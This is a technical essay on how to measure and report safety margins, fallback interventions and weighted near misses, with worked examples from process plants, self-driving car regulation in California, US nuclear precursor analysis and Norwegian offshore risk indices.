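The choice of range greatly affects how large a margin appears. The level margin is only 2% of the permitted contents but 40% of the 50 cubic metres between the alarm at 900 and the limit at 950. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) shows the problem with using a single range for every quantity. Its example combines a vehicle's speed, which can be at most 50 below its limit, with an engine speed that can be up to 2,100 above its threshold. A score of 45 is only about 2% of 2,100, but if it comes from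 the vehicle's speed, it is 90% of the maximum.

Other ways of putting margins on a common scale are often easier to interpret. Dividing a shrinking margin by its rate of change gives the time left before it runs out at the current rate, which we can compare with the time a repair takes. Dividing a margin by the standard deviation seen in normal operation shows how unusual a crossing would be. Margins can also be expressed as probabilities. Nuclear analysts, for example, score an event by the chance that it would have led to core damage.

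I would not rely much on a scaled margin without the original figure beside it. Revising the range can double the scaled margin without making the system any safer.

### The worst moment or the average?

The thousands of readings from a run must be reduced to a few for a monthly report. The standard robustness measure uses only the worst moment, which makes sense because one bad moment can be enough to cause harm. Mehdipour and colleagues object that this discards everything else about the run.

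Suppose one drive has scaled margins of 0.1 and 0.9 at two moments, and another has 0.3 at both. The steady drive scores higher on its worst moment (0.3 against 0.1) but lower on its plain average (0.3 against 0.5). Mehdipour and colleagues propose a geometric average when every margin is positive, which gives the uneven drive $\sqrt{1.1 \times 1.9} - 1 = 0.45$. If any margin is negative, they set the positive ones to zero before averaging, so good moments cannot cancel out a breach.

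Westhofen and colleagues describe two more summaries. The first is the time a run spends below a threshold, and the second also accounts for how far below it the run goes. With a threshold of 3 s for time to collision, a tailgater who spends four seconds at 2 s scores 4 on both. A driver who spends one second at 0.5 s because another car cut in scores 1 on the first and 2.5 on the second. The tailgater scores worse on both, although the other driver came much closer to a crash. Westhofen and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet name the best summary for every purpose, and they call for comparative experiments.

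For now, it is sensible to report both the smallest safety margin and the total time the margin was below a threshold. The smallest margin shows how close the system came to the boundary, but a single faulty reading can determine it. A low percentile is less sensitive to such errors, but it can also leave out a real emergency. For example, the 5th percentile of a one-hour drive excludes the worst three minutes.

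Longer runs also tend to have lower minimum margins because they offer more chances for something to go wrong. If a depot lengthens its routes from one hour to three, its typical minimum margin will probably fall even if the drivers are just as careful. The analyst should compare minimum margins only over equal exposure.

### Reporting the low tail

After summarising each run, the analyst has to summarise the whole set. The mean is a poor choice because the dangerous runs are usually few. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) recommends two measures of the low tail, borrowed from finance. *Value-at-risk* is a percentile, such as the margin that 95% of runs exceed. *Conditional value-at-risk* is the average margin over the worst 5% of runs.

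Imagine two bus fleets that each make 100 trips. For each trip we record the smallest margin to a required following distance. In 95 trips the fleets have identical margins, all at least 3 m. The worst five margins are 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 m in the first fleet, and 2, 1, −1, −4 and −8 m in the second. The fleets' mean margins differ by only 17 cm, and the 5th percentile is positive for both. But the average of the worst five is 1.4 m in the first fleet and −2 m in the second, a difference that a manager ought to know about.

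The variance would also be an inadequate measure. *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2019) points out that variance can miss the harmful side of a lopsided distribution. For example, a fleet's margins may vary because some drivers leave huge gaps, and that variation poses no danger.

Tail measures need a lot of data, since the worst 5% of 100 trips is only five trips. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (2022) uses sampled runs to set a probable lower limit on the margin. The simplest version applies the rule of three to margins instead of accidents. If 300 independent trips all have margins of at least 2 m, we can be 95% confident that at least 99% of trips under the same conditions do too. Estimating the chance of a breach from margins that never reached zero requires further assumptions about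 the shape of the tail.

### When the boundary is uncertain

So far we have assumed that we know where the boundary is. Usually somebody has estimated it, and the estimate has an error of its own. Take the lift rope from the beginning, with a required thickness of 10 mm and a measured thickness of 10.4 mm. Suppose the gauge has a standard error of 0.1 mm, and the required thickness, which comes from a strength calculation, has a standard error of 0.2 mm. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the margin has a standard error of

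$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.22 \text{ mm}.$$

A one-sided 95% lower bound is then $0.4 - 1.645 \times 0.22$, or about 0.03 mm. If the rope loses 0.05 mm a month, the margin will last eight months at the central estimate but less than three weeks at the lower bound. Most of the uncertainty comes from the strength calculation, so a better gauge would hardly help. The maintenance team should test the rope's strength or replace the rope early. The same arithmetic applies to an assumption margin.

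When an engineer knows only the largest possible error, the result of Fainekos and Pappas is more useful. If the measured signal is always within $\delta$ of the true one and its robustness $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\delta$, the true signal also satisfies the requirement. We can report $\varepsilon - \delta$ as the guaranteed margin. The margin needs a similar allowance for changes between readings. If a tank fills at up to 400 cubic metres an hour and a sensor reads its level every three minutes, the tank can gain 20 cubic metres between readings, which equals the whole margin in the earlier example.

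The boundary can also move while the gap and the speeds stay the same. *Probabilistic Safety Analysis using Traffic Microscopic Simulation* (2018) makes the available braking depend on speed, vehicle type, road surface and slope. If ice reduces it from 8 to 2 m/s², the faster of our two followers goes from using 35% of the available braking to needing 141%, but a monitor that still assumes a dry road would report no change. Worn brakes or a heavy load can have a similar effect more slowly, which is more worrying for drift because there is no visible change from one day to the next.

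The Crash Potential Index, one of the measures that Westhofen and colleagues review, accounts for this uncertainty by treating the available braking as a random quantity. It averages over time the probability that the required braking exceeds the available braking. Suppose the available braking on a wet road is normally distributed with a mean of 5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The faster follower, who needs 2.8 m/s², then has about a 1.4% chance of being unable to stop in time at that moment. The slower follower's chance is negligible.

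A monitor should store the state and the boundary separately, along with the date the boundary was last estimated. A margin that stays constant for two years may also mean that nobody has remeasured the boundary.

### Boundaries with many dimensions

Checking each variable against its own limit can miss a limit on their combination. Suppose a vessel may operate at up to 20 bar and up to 200 °C, but the permitted pressure falls linearly from 20 bar at 100 °C to 15 bar at 200 °C. At 180 °C and 15.5 bar, the vessel is 20 °C and 4.5 bar below the separate limits. But the pressure limit at 180 °C is 16 bar, so the actual pressure margin is only 0.5 bar. An operator who compares each reading only with its separate limit would not see how small the margin is.

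An engineer can draw the joint boundary for two quantities on a chart, but for ten, even computing it may be impractical. The traditional method for calculating a reachability value divides the range of each quantity into steps and solves for every combination. At 100 steps each, two quantities give 10,000 combinations and six give a trillion. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) notes that this growth has limited the method's use in robotics.

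Researchers can train a neural network to approximate the value, but the margin then includes the network's errors, so a state with a small positive value may be unsafe. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) uses statistical tests to recover a set of states that is safe with a stated probability, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof that every state in the set is safe. If at most one state in a thousand is unsafe, the system is very likely to be safe in a state picked at random, but a drifting system could return to the same unsafe state every day.

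## Counting how often safety fallbacks intervene

Safety margins can be hard to compute, especially when the boundary has many dimensions. Counting how often a safety fallback acts is easier, and the count comes from real operation. But a drop in the count is easy to misread, since it can mean either that the system has become safer or that the fallback has stopped working.

### What a demand reveals

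*Key Performance Indicators (KPI) for installed SIS* (Goteti, 2017) gives the example of a pressure vessel that can safely hold 5 bar. A controller keeps the pressure at about 3 bar. If the pressure climbs to 3.75 bar, a shutdown system closes the inlet valve, and at 4 bar a relief valve opens and sends gas to a flare.

A demand on any of these devices means that every earlier layer has failed or been used up. If the shutdown system acts, the controller has already lost control of the pressure. If the relief valve opens, the shutdown system has also failed or acted too slowly, and only the strength of the vessel is left. A successful shutdown therefore shows that the shutdown system worked but also that the controller did not, which is why API counts such demands in Tier 3 even when nothing leaks.

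### From demands to accidents

Suppose demands occur $D$ times a year, and the fallback fails on a fraction $p$ of them. The fraction $p$ is the *probability of failure on demand*. If the fallback is the last layer, an accident happens when a demand meets a failed fallback, so the expected number of accidents a year is

$$f \approx D \times p.$$

If there are 0.1 demands a year on the fallback and it fails on 1% of demands, we expect 0.001 accidents a year, or one every thousand years. At one demand a year, we expect one every hundred years. The fallback is as reliable as before, but accidents are ten times as frequent because the earlier layers fail more often.

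The failure probability $p$ depends largely on how often staff test the fallback. A shutdown valve that normally stands open can jam without anyone noticing. If hidden failures occur at a rate of $\lambda$ a year and staff test the valve every $T$ years, a valve that jams stays jammed for half an interval on average, so $p \approx \lambda T/2$. Goteti's valve has a hidden failure rate of about 0.044 a year and a test every two years, which gives $p = 0.044$. If staff test it only every four years, $p$ doubles.

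The simple product stops working when demands are frequent. At one demand a year, it gives 0.044 accidents a year for Goteti's valve, which is the same as the rate at which the valve jams. That is too high, because some tests will find a jammed valve before the next demand. If demands arrive at random, a fuller calculation is

$$f \approx \lambda\left(1 - \frac{1-e^{-DT}}{DT}\right),$$

which gives about 0.025 a year.

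IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, the international standards for automatic safety systems, class a system as low-demand if it is called on to act no more than once a year. Above that rate, engineers have to judge the system by its dangerous failures per hour. If a low-demand system starts being called on more often, the plant no longer meets the conditions its engineers assumed when they calculated the risk.

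The first check compares the observed demand rate with the rate the safety case assumed. In Goteti's example, the controller fails once in ten years, and the company tolerates one serious injury in 10,000 years. The relief valve fails on one demand in a hundred, so the expected frequency of serious injury is $0.1 \times 0.044 \times 0.01 = 0.000044$ a year, less than half the tolerated 0.0001.

Suppose the log shows two demands on the shutdown system in two years. At the assumed rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of two or more demands in that time is below 2%. If the true rate is one a year, the fuller calculation gives about 0.00025 injuries a year, two and a half times the tolerated frequency, even though both safety devices perform as designed. Two events are a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the demand rate is wide, from about 0.12 to 3.6 a year. Even the lower end is above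 the assumed rate, so the site should investigate the controller without waiting for a third demand.

### Estimating failure probabilities from alarm records

Demands on the last layer are usually too rare to show how reliable it is. Pariyani, Seider and colleagues therefore studied the earlier layers, where a plant's alarm system records many successes and failures. *Improve Process Safety with Near-Miss Analysis* (Oktem, Seider and colleagues, 2013) describes the method and applies it to a catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products at a refinery. The unit produced as many as 5,000 to 10,000 alarms a day.

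The method records an abnormal event whenever a measured quantity leaves its normal range, and tracks the event until a safety layer brings the quantity back. Operators respond to a first alarm, then more forcefully to a second. If these responses fail, an override controller acts, and the last layer is an emergency shutdown. Each event counts as a failure for every layer it passed and a success for the layer that stopped it.

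For one key quantity, the unit averaged 142 abnormal events per period over 13 equal periods. The table shows each layer's average failure probability and the number of events that reached it, as implied by these averages.

| Layer | Probability of failure | Events reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' response to the first alarm | 0.074 | about 1,850 |
| Operators' response to the second alarm | 0.851 | about 137 |
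| Override controller | 0.017 | about 116 |
| Emergency shutdown | very uncertain | about 2 |

The operators stopped most events at the first alarm, but 85% of those that got past it also got past the second. A count of shutdowns could not have shown this. Oktem and colleagues conclude that the refinery should concentrate on keeping events from reaching the second alarm.

A hydrogen-producing unit at the gas company Air Liquide may have had the same weakness. In *Risk Analysis using Large Alarm Databases*, Fan, Seider and colleagues analysed three years of its records, containing 2.7 million alarm entries. They found 70,240 abnormal events of the least critical kind, 296 of the middle kind and 5,113 of the most critical kind. If these categories correspond to the refinery's alarm levels, about 7% of events got past the first layer, and 95% of those got past the second. An engineer who counted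 the second alarm as a full layer of protection would badly underestimate the risk at either plant.

To turn such counts into probabilities, the researchers use Bayesian updating, which combines an initial estimate (the prior) with the observed data. In the simplest version, the prior works like a stock of imaginary demands. If it is worth $a$ failures in $m$ demands, and the plant then records $k$ failures in $n$ demands, the new estimate is

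$$\frac{a+k}{m+n}.$$

Suppose an optimistic engineer initially estimates one failure in 100 demands, and a pessimistic one estimates one in five. The operators' response to the first alarm failed about 137 times in 1,850 demands, so the optimist's estimate becomes 0.071 and the pessimist's 0.074, which are nearly the same. If the emergency shutdown had only two demands and succeeded both times, the optimist's estimate would be 0.01 and the pessimist's 0.14, so the results would depend almost entirely on their initial estimates.

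The published method also links the layers through copulas, functions that describe how uncertain quantities vary together. Pariyani, Seider and colleagues (2012) report in *Dynamic risk analysis using alarm databases to improve process safety* that this lets well-observed layers inform the estimates for layers that rarely fail. The approach is reasonable if the layers share a cause of failure, such as poor maintenance. But an operator's quick response to an alarm is not evidence that a shutdown valve can still move.

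For the refinery unit, Oktem and colleagues estimate one emergency shutdown in about eight periods and one accident in about 31. These figures imply that the shutdown system fails one time in five when it is needed. The data include only about two such occasions, so they can have had little influence on that estimate. The article describes weekly updates, and if each period was a week, the estimated accident rate is more than one a year, which is hard to believe for a working refinery. No accident occurred during the study, but there would be about a two in three chance of seeing none even if the estimated accident rate were correct, so the record barely tests it.

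Oktem and colleagues also say that the unit meets safety integrity level 2, which requires a failure probability between 0.001 and 0.01. They base this on the probability that an abnormal event leads to a shutdown, which measures how well the layers before the shutdown system perform. But the level applies to the shutdown system itself, and one failure in five demands is twenty times the permitted maximum.

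Two of the four authors founded the company that sells software for this analysis, so independent confirmation would be useful. For now, the method is much more convincing for identifying which early layer is getting worse than for estimating accident probabilities.

### When a simple controller overrides a complex one

Software engineers also use fallbacks because a complex controller may perform very well and yet be impossible to verify. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, the complex controller normally runs the system while a simpler, verified controller stands by. Before each action by the complex controller, a monitor checks whether the simple one could still recover the system afterward. If it couldn't, the simple controller takes over. The safety argument depends only on the monitor and the simple controller,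 so engineers don't have to prove that the complex one is safe.

Aircraft engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and the standard ASTM F3269 covers how to apply it to aircraft with complex functions. A safety filter adjusts the complex controller's action instead of replacing it. Either way, each override is a demand on the fallback, and the fallback's log should record the count, size and duration of overrides, along with the exposure.

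Even counting overrides requires a rule, because a monitor that switches on and off ten times in two seconds could be logged as ten overrides or one. The team might decide to count overrides less than five seconds apart as a single event, and should then keep to that rule.

The size of an override is the difference between the action the complex controller proposed and the one the system carried out. In the earlier example, a car following 35 m behind another had to brake at 1.7 m/s² or more to satisfy its barrier function. The size of the override would be 1.7 m/s² if the car's planning software had proposed a steady speed, and 2.7 m/s² if it had proposed accelerating at 1 m/s².

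Suppose a filter makes 40 corrections in 1,000 hours of driving, each of 0.2 m/s² for half a second. The next month it makes 20 corrections in 1,000 hours, each of 2 m/s² for three seconds. The count has halved, but the total change in speed imposed by the filter has risen from 4 m/s to 120 m/s, calculated by multiplying each correction's size by its duration and adding the results. The planning software now needs much more correction.

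A Simplex handover replaces the whole action, so the size of the change is less informative. For these handovers, the log should record how close the system came to the safety boundary after the simple controller took over.

Exposure should include only the time when the complex controller was in charge and the monitor was working. A vehicle that spends a fifth of its day under the simple controller has fewer hours in which an override could occur, so a raw count of overrides will make it look better than it is.

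Some overrides are false alarms, and these can be dangerous. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes how a Pony.ai self-driving test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Federal investigators found that the driving system had shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. A diagnostic check could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location. Reviewers should therefore mark each override as necessary or false and count only the necessary ones in the demand rate. A rise in false overrides is also a hazard.

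### What a falling count can mean

Goteti considers what happens to his pressure vessel if the transmitter that measures pressure for the shutdown system fails. The shutdown system can no longer act, so the relief valve is the only safety device left, and the expected injury frequency rises to 0.001 a year, ten times the tolerated level. Meanwhile, the shutdown system logs no demands, so the vessel looks well controlled if judged by that count.

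An intervention count can fall because the system is operating more safely, because someone has moved or disabled the trigger, or because the system now operates just short of the trigger. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs to know how close each run came to the safety boundary, including runs in which the fallback did not intervene.

Suppose the storage tank with a limit of 950 cubic metres has an automatic valve that shuts off the flow at 930. The valve closed in 12 of 500 transfers last year and 3 of 500 this year. The invented figures below show four ways this drop could have happened.

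| | Valve set to close at | Closures | Peak level of 910 to 930 | Peak level above 930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 930 | 12 | 30 | 12 |
| This year, if operators plan transfers better | 930 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| This year, if someone raised the trigger | 945 | 3 | 30 | 12 |
| This year, if someone bypassed the valve for nine months | 930 | 3 | 30 | 12 |
| This year, if operators fill to just below the trigger | 930 | 3 | 90 | 3 |

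The peak levels show that operation improved in only one of the four cases. They look the same whether someone raised the trigger or bypassed the valve, so the site also needs a dated record of trigger settings and bypasses. If the level ever passes the trigger while the valve stays open, the site should investigate at once rather than wait for a trend.

Filling to just below the trigger may be the hardest case to challenge, because the operators are breaking no rule and may be very skilled. But at 925 cubic metres, the tank has room for only 25 more before the limit. If the valve fails, a ship pumping 400 cubic metres an hour will fill that space in less than four minutes.

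The peak readings should come from a different gauge than the one that controls the valve. If both use the same gauge and it starts to read 20 cubic metres too low, the number of valve closures and the recorded peaks will both fall, and the analyst will conclude that operators have improved.

A rising count can also mislead if the site has lowered the trigger. Whenever the trigger changes, the analyst can use last year's peak levels to count the closures the new trigger would have caused, then compare this year's closures with that number.

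### California's disengagement reports

In a self-driving test car, the fallback is often a human driver. For more than a decade, California published what is probably the best-known intervention count for any AI system. From 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies with testing permits to report every *disengagement*. The California Code of Regulations defined this as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the technology failed, or when safety required the test driver to take immediate control. For driverless cars, the definition covered deactivations needed to keep the vehicle, its occupants or the public safe.

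California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) announced the disengagement reports for December 2024 to November 2025. The DMV stated that the reports were not designed for comparing companies, which is a reason not to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

Disengagement counts are hard to compare because the definition of a disengagement depends on someone's judgement of what safety required. Suppose two companies test identical software over 100,000 miles each on the same streets. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and reports 50 disengagements. The other tells them to wait until they see a clear danger, and reports 10, so the more cautious company appears five times worse. Differences in routes can distort the ranking just as much, because drivers have fewer reasons per mile to take over on an empty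 highway than in central San Francisco.

A single company's disengagement counts over time are ambiguous in the same way as the valve closures. They may fall because the software improved, because managers told drivers to wait longer before taking over, or because the cars moved to easier roads.

The reports also left out private roads, simulations, testing in other states and all driving under deployment permits, which companies need in order to charge passengers. By September 2025, Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California State Assembly, and it did not have to report disengagements on commercial trips. As a company moved from testing to commercial service, the reports covered a smaller and smaller share of its driving.

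### What California requires now

California has since abolished the reports. The California DMV announced the adoption of new rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In its statement of reasons, the DMV accepted the industry's argument that drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons that have little to do with safety. The argument is sound, although the companies had an interest in making it.

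The regulations that California DMV adopted replace the single count with several measures:

| Measure | What a company must report |
|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a test driver takes over because of a failure that affects the driving task, with the cause |
| Immobilizations | Each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it, with the minutes it stood there |
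| Hard braking | Each braking above 5 m/s² for at least half a second that cuts speed by 3 m/s or more, on roads with a limit of at least 35 mph |
| Miles | Autonomous miles for each vehicle, separated by type of testing permit |

Companies must also submit crash reports in the federal format. The new measures take effect 120 days after the rules do, in late August 2026 if the rules took effect on the day of adoption. Companies will then report monthly instead of yearly. Most of the measures also apply to commercial service, but the hard-braking measure applies only to testing.

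The rules remove some of the discretion companies used to have, because a company must now report a system failure whatever its simulations predict would have happened without the driver. But an event counts as a system failure only if a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. If the software misjudges a cyclist's path while every component works as designed, and the driver takes over in time, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The old definition covered such takeovers, which may be the most useful early warnings.

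Immobilization reports include duration as well as a count, but they may miss long stops. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The California State Assembly notes that the cars eventually completed their trips. A car that waits ten minutes and then drives on by itself doesn't seem to meet the definition of an immobilization, even if it has held up an ambulance.

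The braking reports are plausibly linked to accidents, because 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Each report also gives the distance to the object and the closing speed when braking was triggered, which is enough to calculate a margin. The margin can help distinguish overreactions from late detections, which a simple count would treat as equal. If a car closes at 12 m/s on an object 30 m away, it needs to brake at only 2.4 m/s² to avoid a collision, so braking at 6 m/s² suggests an overreaction. At 10 m, it needs 7.2 m/s², which suggests that the software detected the object late.

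The California DMV set the braking threshold so that companies would not have to report harmless manoeuvres that might mislead the public. Because the threshold is fixed, no company can change it for itself. But a company could tune its software to brake at 4.9 m/s², just short of the threshold, and its reports would not show whether the cars had become smoother or had begun to brake too gently.

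The exposure figures are weaker, because companies report hard braking only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph but report miles for all public roads together. Suppose a company drives 100,000 miles a month, half of them on these faster roads, and records 20 hard-braking events. It then moves most of its testing to slower streets, drives only 10,000 of its 100,000 miles on the faster roads, and records 4 events. Its published rate falls by 80%, although its cars brake hard just as often per mile on the faster roads as before.

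## Recording near misses and weighting them by how close they came

A *near miss* is an event that would have caused harm if one or a few circumstances had differed. Near misses are more common than accidents, but they vary widely in severity. A simple count gives the same weight to a reactor losing one backup generator for an afternoon as to a reactor losing both during a storm, though the first is mild and the second is serious. Regulators of American nuclear plants and Norwegian oil platforms therefore weight near misses by how close they came to disaster.

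### How the American nuclear regulator scores an event

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its analysts estimate the probability that an event at a plant would have led to reactor core damage. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure.

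Plants must report certain failures and shutdowns to the NRC. Idaho National Laboratory screens 100 to 200 of these reports a year and keeps any that meet at least one criterion, such as a shutdown with complications, a loss of outside power or a failed safety system. This screening removes about 85% of the reports. An analyst then examines the rest, often with a quick calculation based on pessimistic assumptions. An event that scores below the threshold even on those assumptions needs no further work.

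For the remaining events, the analyst uses the NRC's risk model of the plant, which contains the possible accident sequences and a failure probability for each important component. The analyst changes the model to match the event, for example by giving a generator that failed to start a failure probability of 1, and then recalculates the probability of core damage. The initial estimate ignores anything the crew could do to recover from the failures. The analyst then adds plausible repairs and workarounds. A second analyst checks the result, and if the event counts as a precursor, the plant's owner has 30 days to comment.

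If the event included a reactor shutdown or a loss of outside power, its score is the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance of core damage given that the event occurred. If equipment was out of order but was not needed during that time, the score is the resulting increase in the probability of core damage over that time. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that NRC inspectors use the same scale to assign colours to their findings.

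| Score | Class of event | Colour of an inspection finding |
|---|---|---|
| Below $10^{-6}$ | Not a precursor | Green |
| $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | Precursor | White |
| $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | Precursor | Yellow |
| $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | Important precursor | Red |
| $10^{-3}$ or more | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress | Red |

Shutdowns and power losses often need a higher score to be counted. The NRC calculates the score for a permanent loss of feedwater or of the main means of removing heat at each plant. If that score is above $10^{-6}$, it becomes the plant's threshold for shutdowns and power losses. This keeps routine shutdowns out of the count.

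### A small event tree

Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid. Two diesel generators should start, but one fails. If the other also failed, a steam-driven pump could cool the core until its batteries ran out, giving the crew several hours to restore power. If the pump failed too, they would have about an hour. The table gives invented probabilities for each path.

| Second diesel | Steam-driven pump | Power back in time? | Core | Probability |
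|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts (0.98) | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 0.98 |
| Fails (0.02) | Works (0.95) | Yes (0.98) | Safe | 0.01862 |
| Fails (0.02) | Works (0.95) | No (0.02) | Damaged | 0.00038 |
| Fails (0.02) | Fails (0.05) | Yes (0.5) | Safe | 0.0005 |
| Fails (0.02) | Fails (0.05) | No (0.5) | Damaged | 0.0005 |

The probabilities of the two paths to core damage add up to 0.00088, which makes the event an important precursor. The second diesel started and the core was safe, but the analyst still gives that diesel a 2% chance of failing, because a model that treated everything that happened as certain would put the chance of damage at zero for every near miss. The first diesel's failure made core damage fifty times as likely. Before the storm, when that diesel also had a 2% chance of failing, the model would have put the chance of core damage after a loss of grid power at 0.0000176.

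The score depends heavily on whether the diesels fail independently. If a faulty part stopped the first one, the second may contain the same part. Raising the second diesel's failure probability from 0.02 to 0.1 brings the score to 0.0044, which makes the event a significant precursor.

Now suppose there was no storm. A diesel fails a routine test, and engineers conclude that it could not have run at any time in the past 90 days. If the plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year on average, the increase in the probability of core damage is

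$$0.03 \times (0.00088 - 0.0000176) \times \frac{90}{365} \approx 6.4 \times 10^{-6}.$$

That is a precursor with a white finding. If staff had discovered the fault after 14 days, the increase would have been just under $10^{-6}$ and the event would not have counted as a precursor.

Overlapping failures add far more risk. Suppose maintenance staff had taken the other diesel out of service for five of those 90 days. With both diesels unavailable, a loss of grid power would lead to core damage 4.4% of the time. Those five days would add $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$ to the probability of core damage, three times as much as the other 85 days.

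NRC analysts look for such overlaps in the plant's other reports, going back at most a year. But plants don't usually have to report the failure of a single unit if a parallel one can do its job, so the search can miss some overlaps. Analysts find some of these through inspection reports and conversations with regional staff.

### Seventy-four precursors, two of which matter most

*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors for 2024, though some of the results were still preliminary. Plants filed 165 event reports, of which 24 passed the initial screening and nine described precursors. Inspectors found the tenth, an unreported diesel failure at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. In eight of the ten cases, the equipment had been out of order for at least 92 days, so most of these precursors were failures that stayed hidden for months.

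From 2015 to 2024, the NRC identified 74 precursors, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Their rate showed no significant trend (p = 0.6), meaning that if the true rate had stayed constant, chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 60% of the time. Hunter takes the lack of significant increases as a sign that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight are working. That conclusion is too strong, because a test on so few events can easily miss a real change.

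Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each carried about 67 times as much risk as one of the other 72. Preventing all 72 would have reduced the number of precursors by 97% but the risk by only 35%.

The counting rules also distort the raw total. At Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, one faulty diesel counted as two precursors because it served two reactors. At Waterford, a transformer failed in March 2024, causing a fire and an automatic shutdown. The event scored $6 \times 10^{-6}$ but did not count as a precursor, because Waterford's own threshold for shutdowns is $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$. A loss of outside power at South Texas in July counted even though it had a lower score, $4 \times 10^{-6}$.

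The NRC also adds up the precursors' scores in an annual index, so that a serious event counts for more than a mild one. Because the index covers only precursors, it still leaves out the Waterford fire and counts Susquehanna's diesel twice. A total dominated by two events also barely responds to gradual change in the others. In the three years to 2024 there were 16 precursors involving failed emergency diesels, matching the highest three-year total in the programme's history, although the ten-year trend was not significant (p = 0.2). Plants need these diesels most when they lose outside power, which is how both of the most dangerous precursors began. An analyst should therefore keep the counts by type of failure alongside the weighted total.

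A low score can also be luck. In May 2024 an operator at Watts Bar in Tennessee closed the wrong valve while a parallel cooling line was out of service for maintenance, so neither line was usable for four minutes. Inspectors rated the event green, a low score that is reasonable for so short a time. The event may deserve more attention as a sign of drift, because if operators keep making such mistakes, somebody will eventually take longer than four minutes to notice one.

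The NRC has also changed its scoring, adding earthquakes to its analyses of failed equipment in 2018 and high winds in 2020, so a failure in 2024 can score higher than an identical one in 2015. To compare the two years fairly, an analyst would have to rescore the older failure with the newer model. The models also omit accident sequences that nobody has thought of.

The NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on 16 June 2026 and its *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) the same month. According to the NRC, no event at a commercial nuclear plant met the criteria for an abnormal occurrence, which cover all significant precursors. This is only mildly reassuring, since significant precursors are very rare. The last was the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002, which scored $6 \times 10^{-3}$, and the NRC could score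 it only after workers had found the damage.

### Norway's weighted index for oil platforms

In the late 1990s, Norwegian unions and authorities feared that offshore work was becoming more dangerous, while managers said it had never been safer. The regulator set up the Risk Level Project (RNNP, its Norwegian initials) to provide figures that both sides could accept. *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas* (Vinnem, 2025) reports that the project's first report, published in 2001, largely settled the dispute. Vinnem developed the method and coordinated the project for its first decade, so he is not neutral, but he is frank about the project's recent lack of progress.

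RNNP collects precursors from all Norwegian installations. The Petroleum Safety Authority, as the regulator was then called, listed flammable leaks, loss of control over a well, fires, ship collisions and structural damage among the events that could lead to a major accident. Each precursor receives a weight $w$, the number of deaths to expect once such an event has begun. The weight depends on how severe the event was and on the type of installation. Analysts add up the weights and divide by $H$, the hours worked, to get a rate per 100 million hours:

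$$R = \frac{10^8}{H}\sum_i w_i.$$

Suppose an industry works 50 million hours a year. In one year it has 30 small leaks with a weight of 0.01 each and 10 well incidents with a weight of 0.02 each, so the weights add up to 0.5 and $R$ is 1.0. The next year it has 20 small leaks, 5 well incidents and one large leak on a crowded platform, with a weight of 0.9. The number of precursors falls from 40 to 26, but the weights add up to 1.2 and $R$ rises to 2.4.

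The number of precursors fell from around 100 a year just after 2000 to a little under 40 for most of the decade after 2013, and then to 26 in 2023. Vinnem says it is too early to tell whether the last drop will persist. The weighted index fell more steeply than the count in the first half of the period and has been fairly stable since. It still jumps whenever a severe event occurs, so RNNP also publishes a three-year average. The average is easier to read but slower to respond, because only a third of a sudden rise shows up in the first year.

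The improvement stopped about the time oil prices collapsed. A 2023 study by the consultancy Safetec found that suppliers had been working under much worse conditions since they renegotiated their contracts, and concluded that the risk of major accidents would rise. Vinnem thinks low prices probably contributed to the stagnation, though nobody has established a causal link. If Safetec is right, the weighted index has been slow to reflect a danger that began with cost pressure, much as Rasmussen's model would predict.

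One possible reason is that the weights reflect little about the state of a platform's defences at the time. As Vinnem describes them, two equal leaks on similar platforms would receive the same weight even if one platform's gas detectors were out of order. The NRC would adjust its model for the broken detectors. That takes much more work for each event, but it shows when a familiar kind of event has become more dangerous. RNNP partly compensates by separately publishing safety equipment test results.

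Both programmes also record too few precursors to reveal much about a single site. RNNP does not publish its precursor index even by company. It has published company figures for unignited gas leaks, but under code numbers, so that each company could recognise only its own.

### When people choose what to report

A leak large enough to enter RNNP's count is hard to hide, but many near misses leave no trace unless somebody decides to report them. The number of reports can therefore change even when the number of near misses doesn't. A target for fewer near misses can discourage reporting, while making reporting easier or safer can increase it.

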